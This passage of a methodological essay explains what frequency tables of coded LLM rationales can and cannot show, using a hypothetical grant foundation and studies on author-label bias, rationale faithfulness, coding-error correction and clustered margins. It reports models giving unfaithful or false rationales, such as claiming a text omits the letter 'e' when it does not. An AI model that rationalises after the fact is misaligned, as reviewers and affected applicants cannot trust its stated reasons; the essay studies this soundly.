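Henseke and colleagues conclude that the scores are "internally consistent" with the justifications, and the results support this. The results do not show that the models based their scores on the reasons they gave, although readers could infer this from the appendix heading, which describes the scores as grounded in the written justifications.

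But a rationale can fit the score whether it is a faithful report or a rationalisation. Suppose the grant foundation finds that proposals average 7.5 when the rationale praises feasibility and 4 when the rationale criticises it. The model may have based the score on the work plan and reported that. Or it may have based the score on the university's name and then written a comment about the work plan to match. In both cases, a rationale that follows a score of 4 will usually contain a criticism.

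Comparing repeated ratings of the same proposal doesn't show whether the model's reasons affected its scores. If chance produces a 4 in one run and an 8 in another, the model will probably write a criticism after the 4 and praise after the 8. The coded reasons would then predict the scores even though they had played no part in producing them.

Bayes' rule shows how little such coherence reveals. In the formula, C means that the text and score cohere, F that the explanation is faithful, and R that it is a rationalisation:

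P(F | C) / P(R | C) = [P(C | F) / P(C | R)] × [P(F) / P(R)]

Suppose that 95% of faithful explanations and 90% of rationalisations would fit their scores, and that the two kinds seem equally likely beforehand. If an explanation fits its score, the odds that it is faithful are then 0.95 to 0.90, so the probability rises only from 50% to about 51%.

Coherence does rule out justifications that are boilerplate unrelated to the scores, like the reasons that Pandey and Jajoo shuffled among survey answers. To distinguish faithful reports from rationalisations, researchers need a test in which the two would produce different results. For instance, they could add a legal requirement for human approval to an occupation's description, then check whether scores fall and the justifications mention the requirement. They could also have a model justify a false score, as *Beyond Sycophancy* did with false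 answers to moral dilemmas.

The analysis of the tags also cannot show why some models gave much higher exposure scores than others, because it adjusts for each model's general level. This was the largest disagreement between the raters, with the share of British jobs scored above 0.5 ranging from under 0.1% to 38% depending on the model.

### Reasons that change with the author label

The coded reasons in *The human-authorship halo* provide stronger evidence because the researchers used them to measure the effect of a change they made. The experiment used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in 99 styles. Fourteen models wrote their own versions of 30 of these exercises. The same models then compared each new version with the English translation of Queneau's, chose the one that better matched the required style, and gave a brief reason.

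Each judge saw every pair of texts without labels, with accurate labels that identified the human and AI authors, and with those labels reversed. Judges chose the AI-written text 39.9% of the time when its label was accurate and 65.7% when the label attributed it to a human. For the coding, the researchers paired each judge's rationales for the same two texts under accurate and reversed labels, which gave 5,846 pairs.

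The researchers developed a codebook of six criteria to describe arguments that recurred in the rationales. Three model coders recorded which text each criterion in a rationale favoured, and a code counted if at least two coders agreed. The table shows how often a criterion that appeared in both rationales switched from favouring one text to favouring the other when the labels were reversed.

| Criterion | Switched to the other text |
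|---|---|
| Following a formal rule | 30.1% |
| Words, spelling and sounds | About 30% |
| Fit with the genre | About 30% |
| Natural voice | About 25% |
| Novelty | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 9.0% |

Between 85% and 97% of these switches, depending on the criterion, favoured the text labelled as human. In one science-fiction exercise, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented vocabulary when the text was correctly labelled as human, but criticised it as excessive when the text was labelled as AI.

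The texts and the judge were the same in both conditions, so the labels must have caused the consistent shift towards the human label. This conclusion holds even if the rationales are unfaithful and the models invented every one after the fact, because it concerns what the models wrote, not why they chose a text.

The grant foundation could use the same method when it swaps the universities' names. Suppose 70% of rationales praise feasibility when a proposal carries a famous university's name, and 50% do when it carries an obscure one's. If that difference is larger than chance would produce, the name affected what the model wrote about feasibility, even if no rationale mentioned the university.

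Some verdicts in the study probably changed by chance, because each judge compared each pair only once under each set of labels. The verdict changed in 32.5% of the pairs, while the share of choices for the AI-written text rose by 25.8 percentage points, so about 29% of verdicts moved towards the text labelled as human and about 3% moved away from it. If chance is equally likely to move a verdict either way, it could explain about seven of the 32.5 points. The paper's statement that the label alone reversed one verdict in three is therefore somewhat too strong, but most of the effect remains.

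The low rates for clarity and novelty also provide limited support for the researchers' suggestion that these judgements depend more on the texts and less on the labels, because the rates include only criteria that appeared in both rationales. Suppose judges mention clarity only when they prefer the AI-written text, since Queneau's experiments are often hard to follow. A judge that switched to Queneau would then stop mentioning clarity, and the calculation would exclude that pair. Clarity would appear stable even if judges stopped citing it whenever it no longer supported their choice. Agreement between coders on novelty was also modest, so the exact rate for that criterion is especially uncertain.

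The data support an effect of labels on both verdicts and stated reasons, but they don't show that labels change verdicts by changing how the judge applies the criteria. When the verdict changed, at least one criterion switched sides in 96% of pairs, compared with about 1% when the verdict stayed the same. The label could have changed the judge's assessment of the vocabulary, which then changed the verdict, or it could have changed the verdict directly, after which the judge assessed the vocabulary to match. The paper warns that its codes are not a map of the models' internal process, but elsewhere it describes labels as reweighting the dimensions of judgement, which the data don't support.

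Some rationales were also false. In an earlier experiment with versions by GPT-4, one exercise required a text without the letter "e". The translation of Queneau's version obeyed the rule, but GPT-4's version contained the letter nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9% of runs when its label was accurate and in 63.9% when the label named a human author. GPT-4o Mini's rationale for choosing it was that the text effectively omitted the letter. Readers can check the text and see that this is false, but that doesn't tell them why the model chose it.

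### Similar themes in human and model rationales

*HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support in conversation, uses coded reasons to compare human and model judges. Judges read a conversation with someone in distress and chose the better of two replies. Human judges explained their choices in their own words. Model judges received a rubric with five dimensions and organised their rationales around it. The dimensions included whether a reply acknowledges the person's feelings and whether it responds to the details of the situation.

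The researchers mapped both sets of rationales to a shared codebook of themes, such as naming a feeling or suggesting a practical next step, and linked these themes to the rubric. In describing this coding, they do not say how many rationales there were or who coded them. They checked a separate coding of the replies against human judgements, with good results, but describe no such check for the rationales.

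Human and model judges agreed on the better reply in 78.7% of comparisons. When they agreed, their rationales matched on 68% of themes, meaning that both mentioned a theme or both left it out. The paper calls this substantial because the human judges had not seen the rubric, and concludes that people and models often attend to similar properties. The abstract describes an "emerging convergence in the criteria" for judging support.

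The 68% overlap is hard to interpret because it counts shared omissions as matches, and human and model rationales will often match by chance. If humans and the model each mention a given theme in 20% of their rationales, independently of each other, they will match in 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of cases. The reported overlap could therefore occur even if the human and model rationales had no connection beyond how often they mentioned themes. If both mentioned each theme half the time, chance would produce only 50%, and 68% would indicate some real agreement. *HEART* doesn't report the mention rates needed to choose between these possibilities.

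Another problem is that the rubric specified which qualities the models should discuss, and the codebook sorted everyone's remarks into themes connected with those qualities. Some overlap would be unsurprising even if the models would have given quite different reasons without the rubric. The human judges also used the rubric according to the caption to a diagram of the procedure, but not according to the main text.

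Comparing only cases where people and models chose the same reply makes their reasons more likely to match. If the winning reply names the person's sadness and the other doesn't, both judges can cite that difference, whatever decided their choices. As the results of Cao and colleagues illustrate, similar descriptions don't show that judges give the same weight to what they describe.

A better test would include some model judges without a rubric and others with a different one. The researchers could then compare the themes in cases of agreement and disagreement, count shared mentions separately from shared omissions, and subtract the overlap expected by chance. Even then, the result would show only whether people and models give similar reasons. To find out whether they use the same criteria, the researchers would have to edit the replies, for instance by removing a sentence that names a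 feeling, and compare how people's and models' verdicts change.

### Comparing the designs

The table shows which conclusions each study design can support. Only the experiment with author labels changed a possible influence on the rationales while keeping the texts and judges the same.

| Study | Rationales | Codebook and coder | Comparison | Conclusion the design supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
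| Tan and colleagues | 5,599 from models; 1,574 from people | Ten preset reasons and three from a pilot; one model | Required model texts with optional human texts | Two models used the template more than people did; people appealed to intuition more often |
| Henseke and colleagues | 18,583 from models | 14 fixed tags; one model, with a second recoding part of the set | Tags with scores, including within the same activity and occupation | Justifications fit the scores |
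| *The human-authorship halo* | 5,846 pairs from models | Six criteria developed for the rationales; three models | The same judge and texts under accurate and reversed labels | Author labels change both verdicts and stated reasons |
| *HEART* | Number not stated | Themes linked to the models' rubric; coder not stated | Human and model reasons where both chose the same reply | Reasons matched on 68% of themes, possibly by chance |

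## What code frequencies can and cannot support

Readers may draw four kinds of claim from a table of code frequencies, and each kind needs different evidence. The examples come from the grant foundation.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What the rationales say | 62% of the rationales cite feasibility | A coder of known accuracy and a margin of error |
| How this differs between models or conditions | Model A cites the budget more often than model B | The same proposals, prompt and format for both, and the coder's accuracy on each |
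| Whether the codes predict new ratings | Proposals whose rationales praise feasibility get higher ratings | A test on proposals that played no part in finding the pattern |
| Whether a criterion drove the ratings | A realistic work plan raises the rating | New ratings of the same proposals with the work plans changed |

Better coding of the rationales strengthens the first three claims but not the last. The foundation could test the last claim without reading the rationales, by editing work plans and comparing the ratings.

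Wang (2026) draws similar distinctions in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, a position paper on the growing use of language models to predict what people will choose and say why. Wang separates predicting a decision from generating a rationale for it and from explaining it. Accurate predictions of new choices are evidence that a model can predict decisions, and readers' judgements that an account is plausible are evidence that it can generate rationales. Crediting it with explanation requires evidence that the account tracks whatever produced the decision.

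Wang's main example is a model that predicts people's choices between gambles and attributes them to loss aversion, a stronger reaction to losses than to equal gains. A system that used another method and then added psychological vocabulary could predict the choices equally well. To tell the two apart, researchers could change the reference point from which people count gains and losses, or use gambles for which loss aversion and a general dislike of risk predict different choices. Wang's rule is to credit models "for the strongest claim their evidence warrants, and no stronger".

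The foundation's case differs because the same model makes the decision and gives the reason. Wang's argument still applies, since a plausible reason is no better evidence of a cause here. The test is also easier to run, because the foundation can show its model an altered proposal in a fresh conversation, whereas a person remembers the first version of a question.

### Correcting a count for coding errors

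The foundation's coder marked the budget as a reason in 8% of the 1,000 rationales. Suppose the staff draw 250 of these rationales at random and code them by hand. They find 10 that cite the budget as a reason. The coder had marked eight of those 10, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it finds, is 0.80. It had correctly left 228 of the other 240 unmarked, so its specificity is 0.95.

The observed rate combines correct marks and false ones:

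observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the true rate, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the budget, the corrected share is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.04, so about 40 of the 1,000 rationales cite the budget, half the number in the table. The coder finds 32 of them and wrongly marks 48 of the other 960, so most of the rationales coded as "budget" don't cite it.

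*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to models that judge answers as right or wrong, and shows that such errors raise low rates and lower high ones. With the coder's error rates for the budget, the line between low and high is 20%. If the coder made the same errors on feasibility, the 62% would be corrected to 76%. But accuracy differs between codes, so the foundation has to measure it for each. For example, the coder's specificity for the applicant's institution must be well above 0.95, because at 0.95 it would have marked dozens of rationales by mistake instead of none.

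The corrected 4% is also uncertain, because the error rates come from only 250 rationales. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use gives a 95% margin of about 4.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0% to about 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Very few rationales cite the budget, so a small change in the rate of false marks has a large effect on the corrected estimate.

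In this case, the staff would do better to ignore the model coder and use their hand-coded sample. They found the budget in 10 of 250 randomly chosen rationales, which is also 4%, with a margin of error of only 2.4 points. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected model coder gives a more reliable estimate than hand-coding alone. The model coder needs to be fairly accurate, so one that is wrong about most of the rationales it marks is a poor candidate.

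### Repeated runs and the margin of error

For 62% of 1,000 independent rationales, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 points

But the foundation has only 200 proposals, with five rationales for each. If the model praises a work plan in one run, it will probably do so in the next, so the second rationale adds little information. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

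design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of rationales per proposal, and ρ is the within-proposal correlation. If ρ is 0, two rationales for the same proposal are no more alike than two for different proposals. If ρ is 1, all five rationales for a proposal always receive the same code. With an assumed correlation of 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8. The margin grows by a factor of √3.8, from 3.0 to 5.9 points, so the interval for feasibility runs from 56% to 68%.

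The 1,000 rationales therefore provide about as much information as 263 independent ones. Running the model 20 times on each proposal would produce 4,000 rationales, but these would be equivalent to only about 280 independent ones. The foundation needs more proposals to narrow the interval much.

The right margin of error also depends on the claim. The 5.9-point margin applies to claims about proposals of this kind in general. For a claim about how often the model would cite feasibility for these 200 proposals, only the variation between runs matters, and the margin falls to about 1.6 points. A claim about the 1,000 existing texts has no sampling error, though it can still contain coding errors.

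The foundation can avoid assuming a correlation by using a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and records how much the result varies. Each draw should take a whole proposal with all five of its rationales. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, likewise resamples the units that match the evaluation's design.

Rationales from other models may not be independent either. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers. So a second model would probably add less new information to the foundation's sample than a second person would.

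### Comparing models and conditions

A comparison of code frequencies between models is fair only if everything else is the same. In the housing survey by Cai and colleagues, writing the explanation first raised mentions of distance by 14 to 34 percentage points, so a reader could easily mistake a difference in format for a difference between models.

The coder can also create a difference between models. Suppose two models each cite the budget as a reason in 10% of their rationales. Model A writes tersely, while Model B often restates the budget as a plain fact, which the coder sometimes mistakes for a reason. The coder's sensitivity is 0.80 for both models, but its specificity is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B.

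| | Model A | Model B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Rate according to the coder | 12.5% | 21.5% | 9 |
| Corrected with the error rates for model A | 10% | 22% | 12 |

Correcting both counts with the error rates for model A makes the false difference larger, because the formula divides B's excess marks by 0.75. In Fiedler's simulations of judges that mark answers as right or wrong, a shared correction gave worse results than no correction when the judge's accuracy differed greatly between two models.

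Fiedler also found the problem in real data. The judge Mistral Large marked biology answers by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. A shared correction produced a confident estimate that wrongly favoured the weaker model. Fiedler recommends reporting this measure for each model. Similar values suggest that a shared correction is safe but don't prove it, because a lower sensitivity and a higher specificity can cancel out.

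Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, point out that even a coder with 95% accuracy can badly distort an estimate if its errors depend on what the researcher is studying. Suppose half of 1,000 rationales concern famous universities, and the coder wrongly marks novelty in 50 of those 500 but makes no other mistakes. The coder is right 95% of the time, but the model will appear to cite novelty 10 points more often for famous universities than for others if the true rates are equal. In their demonstrations, Camuffo and colleagues found that small choices, such as the wording of the coder's prompt or the choice of model, could shift results by 12 to 85 points. The foundation should therefore use the same coder, with the same prompt, for everything it compares.

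### Using a hand-coded sample to correct the rest

Researchers can avoid assuming the same error rates for every group by hand-coding a random sample and using it to correct the model's codes for all the texts. Two families of methods do this, design-based supervised learning and prediction-powered inference. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, give a formula that covers both:

ỹ = g + (S / π) × (Y − g)

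For each rationale, Y is the human code and g is the prediction of Y from the model coder's output. S is 1 if the rationale is in the hand-coded sample and 0 if not, and π is the probability that it was chosen for the sample. In the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, g is the model's code. In design-based supervised learning, g comes from a statistical model trained on the hand-coded sample to predict Y.

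The foundation's staff hand-coded 250 of the 1,000 rationales, so π is 0.25, and each rationale in the sample also stands for three outside it. Outside the sample, the coder's marks stay as they are. A false mark in the sample becomes 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, and a missed reason becomes 0 + 4 × (1 − 0) = 4. These values make no sense as codes for single rationales, but the average over all 1,000 rationales is right. The coder made 12 false marks and missed two reasons in the sample, a net excess of 10. Multiplying this by four gives 40, and subtracting that from the coder's total of 80 leaves 40, or 4% of the rationales.

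Unlike Rogan and Gladen's formula, this method lets the foundation put the corrected values into a regression, for example to test whether rationales for famous universities cite novelty more often. The correction still works if the coder makes different errors for different universities, because the random sample contains those errors in proportion. However, every rationale must have had a known chance of selection. If the staff picked the rationales that looked interesting, the correction could make the estimates worse.

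Fang and colleagues list free R and Python software for these methods. The methods all treat the human codes as correct. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which proposed design-based supervised learning, acknowledges that this method can be sensitive to mistakes in the human codes.

Such corrections fix only errors in coding the rationales. Even if the staff coded all 1,000 correctly, the foundation would know exactly how often the model cited the budget, but not whether the budget affected any rating.

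### How often model coding leads to wrong conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when researchers use model codes without correction in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They had 18 models code the texts for 37 tasks from published social science datasets, then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether British Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the human codes and again with the model codes, and counted an error if the two results differed in statistical significance or direction.

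| Coder | Found a difference that human codes did not show | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random codes | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human codes, so it is not the share of published findings that are wrong. That share depends on how many of the hypotheses that researchers test are true. Some errors are minor. If the human codes give a p-value of 0.04 and the model codes give 0.06, the two results nearly agree but count as a contradiction. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but also occurred well away from it. All the models are at least a generation old, so current ones may do better.

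Baumann and colleagues also looked at deliberate manipulation. In 94.4% of cases where the human codes showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 69.7%. Good agreement between human coders did not predict a lower risk, so a high kappa among the foundation's staff would not show that a model can safely take over the coding.

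Adding human codes to uncorrected model codes left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%, compared with about 10% for 100 human codes alone. Design-based supervised learning and a related method, confidence-driven inference, reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human codes alone gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

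Wang and Li's results are more favourable to combining human and model codes. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to code news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and measured how far the regression estimates were from those based on all the human codes. In each of the nine combinations of model and dataset, design-based supervised learning gave smaller errors than the hand-coded sample alone, whether the models gave a single code or a probability for each category. Probabilities reduced the errors slightly more. The simplest correction, applied to single codes, gave larger errors than the hand-coded sample for all three models on both the comments and the protest reports. The two studies also measure different things, since an estimate can become more accurate without being statistically significant. The safest course for the foundation is to have people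 code a random sample first, and to add model codes only if they narrow the interval.

### Why a frequency table can't link reasons to ratings

If someone at the foundation accidentally shuffled the rationales, so that each proposal got one written for another, the table of frequencies would not change. Four invented proposals illustrate this.

| Proposal | Rating | Rationale praises feasibility | After shuffling |
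|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 8 | Yes | No |
| C | 4 | No | Yes |
| D | 4 | No | No |

Half the rationales in each column praise feasibility. Before the shuffle, proposals whose rationales praise feasibility have an average rating of 8, and the others average 4. After the shuffle, both groups average 6. The frequency stays the same because it is the number of marked rationales divided by the total, and neither number depends on which proposal a rationale belongs to. The 62% therefore can't show that the reasons are related to the ratings, however accurate the coding is.

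To test whether the codes predict the ratings, the foundation has to keep each rationale with its rating. It could fit a regression on the codes from 150 proposals and use it to predict the ratings of the other 50. All five runs of a proposal must stay in the same group, or the regression will be tested on proposals that were used to fit it. Its predictions should be more accurate than those from a regression without the codes and those from one with shuffled codes. Pandey and Jajoo ran both comparisons on their sunscreen data.

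If the model writes the rating first, the text that supplies the codes doesn't exist until after the rating, so predicting the rating from the codes is not a forecast in the ordinary sense. As with the justifications that Henseke and colleagues coded, a successful test would show that the reasons aren't boilerplate, but the model could still have invented them to suit each rating. Wang suggests swapping rationales or outcomes as one way to test an account, but also asks whether a system that merely rationalises would pass the same test.

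### From zero mentions to a test of influence

The 0% for the applicant's institution supports a claim about what the model writes. If something never occurs in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Counting each of the 200 proposals only once, because repeated runs on the same proposal may not be independent, gives an upper limit of 1.5%. So the model probably cites the institution in fewer than 1.5% of its rationales for similar proposals, provided the coder would have recognised such a reason.

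Now suppose the foundation replaces obscure colleges with famous universities, and the mean rating rises from 5.8 to 6.6. The 0% is still correct, because the model never gave the institution as a reason, but anyone who took it to mean that the institution played no part would be wrong. The table would have contained the same 0% if the swap had changed nothing.

This swap is also close to the smallest experiment that would support a claim about a criterion. The foundation could run it on 50 randomly chosen proposals with the original prompt, including the request for a rationale. Rating both copies of each proposal five times would take 500 requests. For each proposal, the foundation would subtract the average rating of one copy from that of the other.

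If these 50 differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% margin on their mean is 1.96 × 1.5 / √50 ≈ 0.4. An average difference of 0.8 would have an interval from 0.4 to 1.2, which excludes zero. A third copy naming another equally famous university would help show whether any change of name moves the ratings. The foundation could then write, "With this prompt, naming a famous university instead of an obscure college raised the model's ratings by an average of 0.8 points." The same runs would also give the acknowledgement rate for the university's name.

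The experiment would not show whether feasibility affects the ratings, because testing that requires editing the work plans. Ranking feasibility and prestige by their effect on ratings is harder still, because the result depends on the size of the edits. For example, ruining a work plan may lower a rating more than substituting a slightly less famous university, even if the model is very sensitive to prestige.

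### Reporting the counts

If the foundation has run no such experiment, it can still publish the table as a description of what the model wrote. Readers need the following information to interpret it:

- The denominator. The foundation should give the numbers of proposals, runs and rationales, and mention any missing answers. Breaking the total down can help too. If 70 of the 80 budget codes come from the 40 proposals above the foundation's spending limit, the rate is 35% for those proposals and about 1% for the rest.
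- The coding rules. Readers need to know whether a rationale can receive several codes, what share the coder marked as "other" and what share gave no reason.
- The source of the text. This includes the model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings, whether the rating or the rationale came first, and whether the model wrote a reasoning trace.
- The coder's accuracy. The foundation should report sensitivity and specificity for each code, with the number of hand-coded rationales behind them.
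- Intervals that allow for repeated runs.

The accuracy figures should come from rationales that were not used to develop the coder. Fang and colleagues explain that if researchers try several prompts on the same texts and keep the best, its score will be partly luck. They suggest using 10% to 20% of the hand-coded texts to develop prompts, 40% to 60% to choose between them, and the remaining 20% to 30% only to measure the chosen prompt's accuracy.

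The foundation should also avoid significance tests that it didn't plan. A table with several codes makes many comparisons possible, by subject, university or size of budget. If none of 20 independent comparisons reflects a real difference, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The foundation can still report anything else it notices as an observation to test on new proposals. Baumann and colleagues recommend fixing the hypotheses, models and prompts in advance and reporting every combination tried.

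The wording matters as much as the numbers. This sentence claims too much:

"The model bases its ratings mainly on feasibility (62%) and novelty (40%), gives little weight to the budget (8%) and ignores the applicant's institution (0%)."

The verbs "bases", "gives little weight to" and "ignores" all describe influence, which nobody has measured. An accurate version would be:

"The model rated 200 proposals five times each and wrote a one-sentence rationale after each rating. The coder marked feasibility as a reason in 62% of the 1,000 rationales (95% interval 56% to 68%), novelty in 40% (34% to 46%), the budget in 8% (about 4% after correction for coding errors) and the applicant's institution in none. We did not test whether any of these factors affected the ratings."

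### Does descriptive reporting waste information?

Someone at the foundation might object that this is too cautious and wastes the data. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped to predict the behaviour of every model they tested, and the reasons Pandey and Jajoo coded improved predictions of the women's ratings. On this view, stated reasons are informative enough that a model citing feasibility in 62% of its rationales probably responds to feasibility.

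The objection is right that rationales contain useful evidence. But both studies kept each explanation linked to its case, and the frequency table discards that link. The foundation can preserve it by publishing each case's codes alongside its ratings, so that others can test what the codes predict. It can also treat frequent reasons as hypotheses. Wang accepts that models can be credited with suggesting explanations worth testing, and the 62% figure is a good reason to edit the work plans early. But testing only the frequent codes would leave out the institution.

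For some purposes, the foundation only needs to know what the model writes. If it sends the rationales to applicants as feedback, the table describes what applicants will read. A high share of rationales with no reason would then be a problem, whatever produced the ratings.

The case is different when people act on a claim about causes. If the foundation announces that feasibility determines the ratings, rejected applicants will spend weeks rewriting their work plans. That effort would be wasted if they had lost the points because of their university's name. The foundation made 1,000 requests to produce its table, and it could test the name's effect with 500 more.
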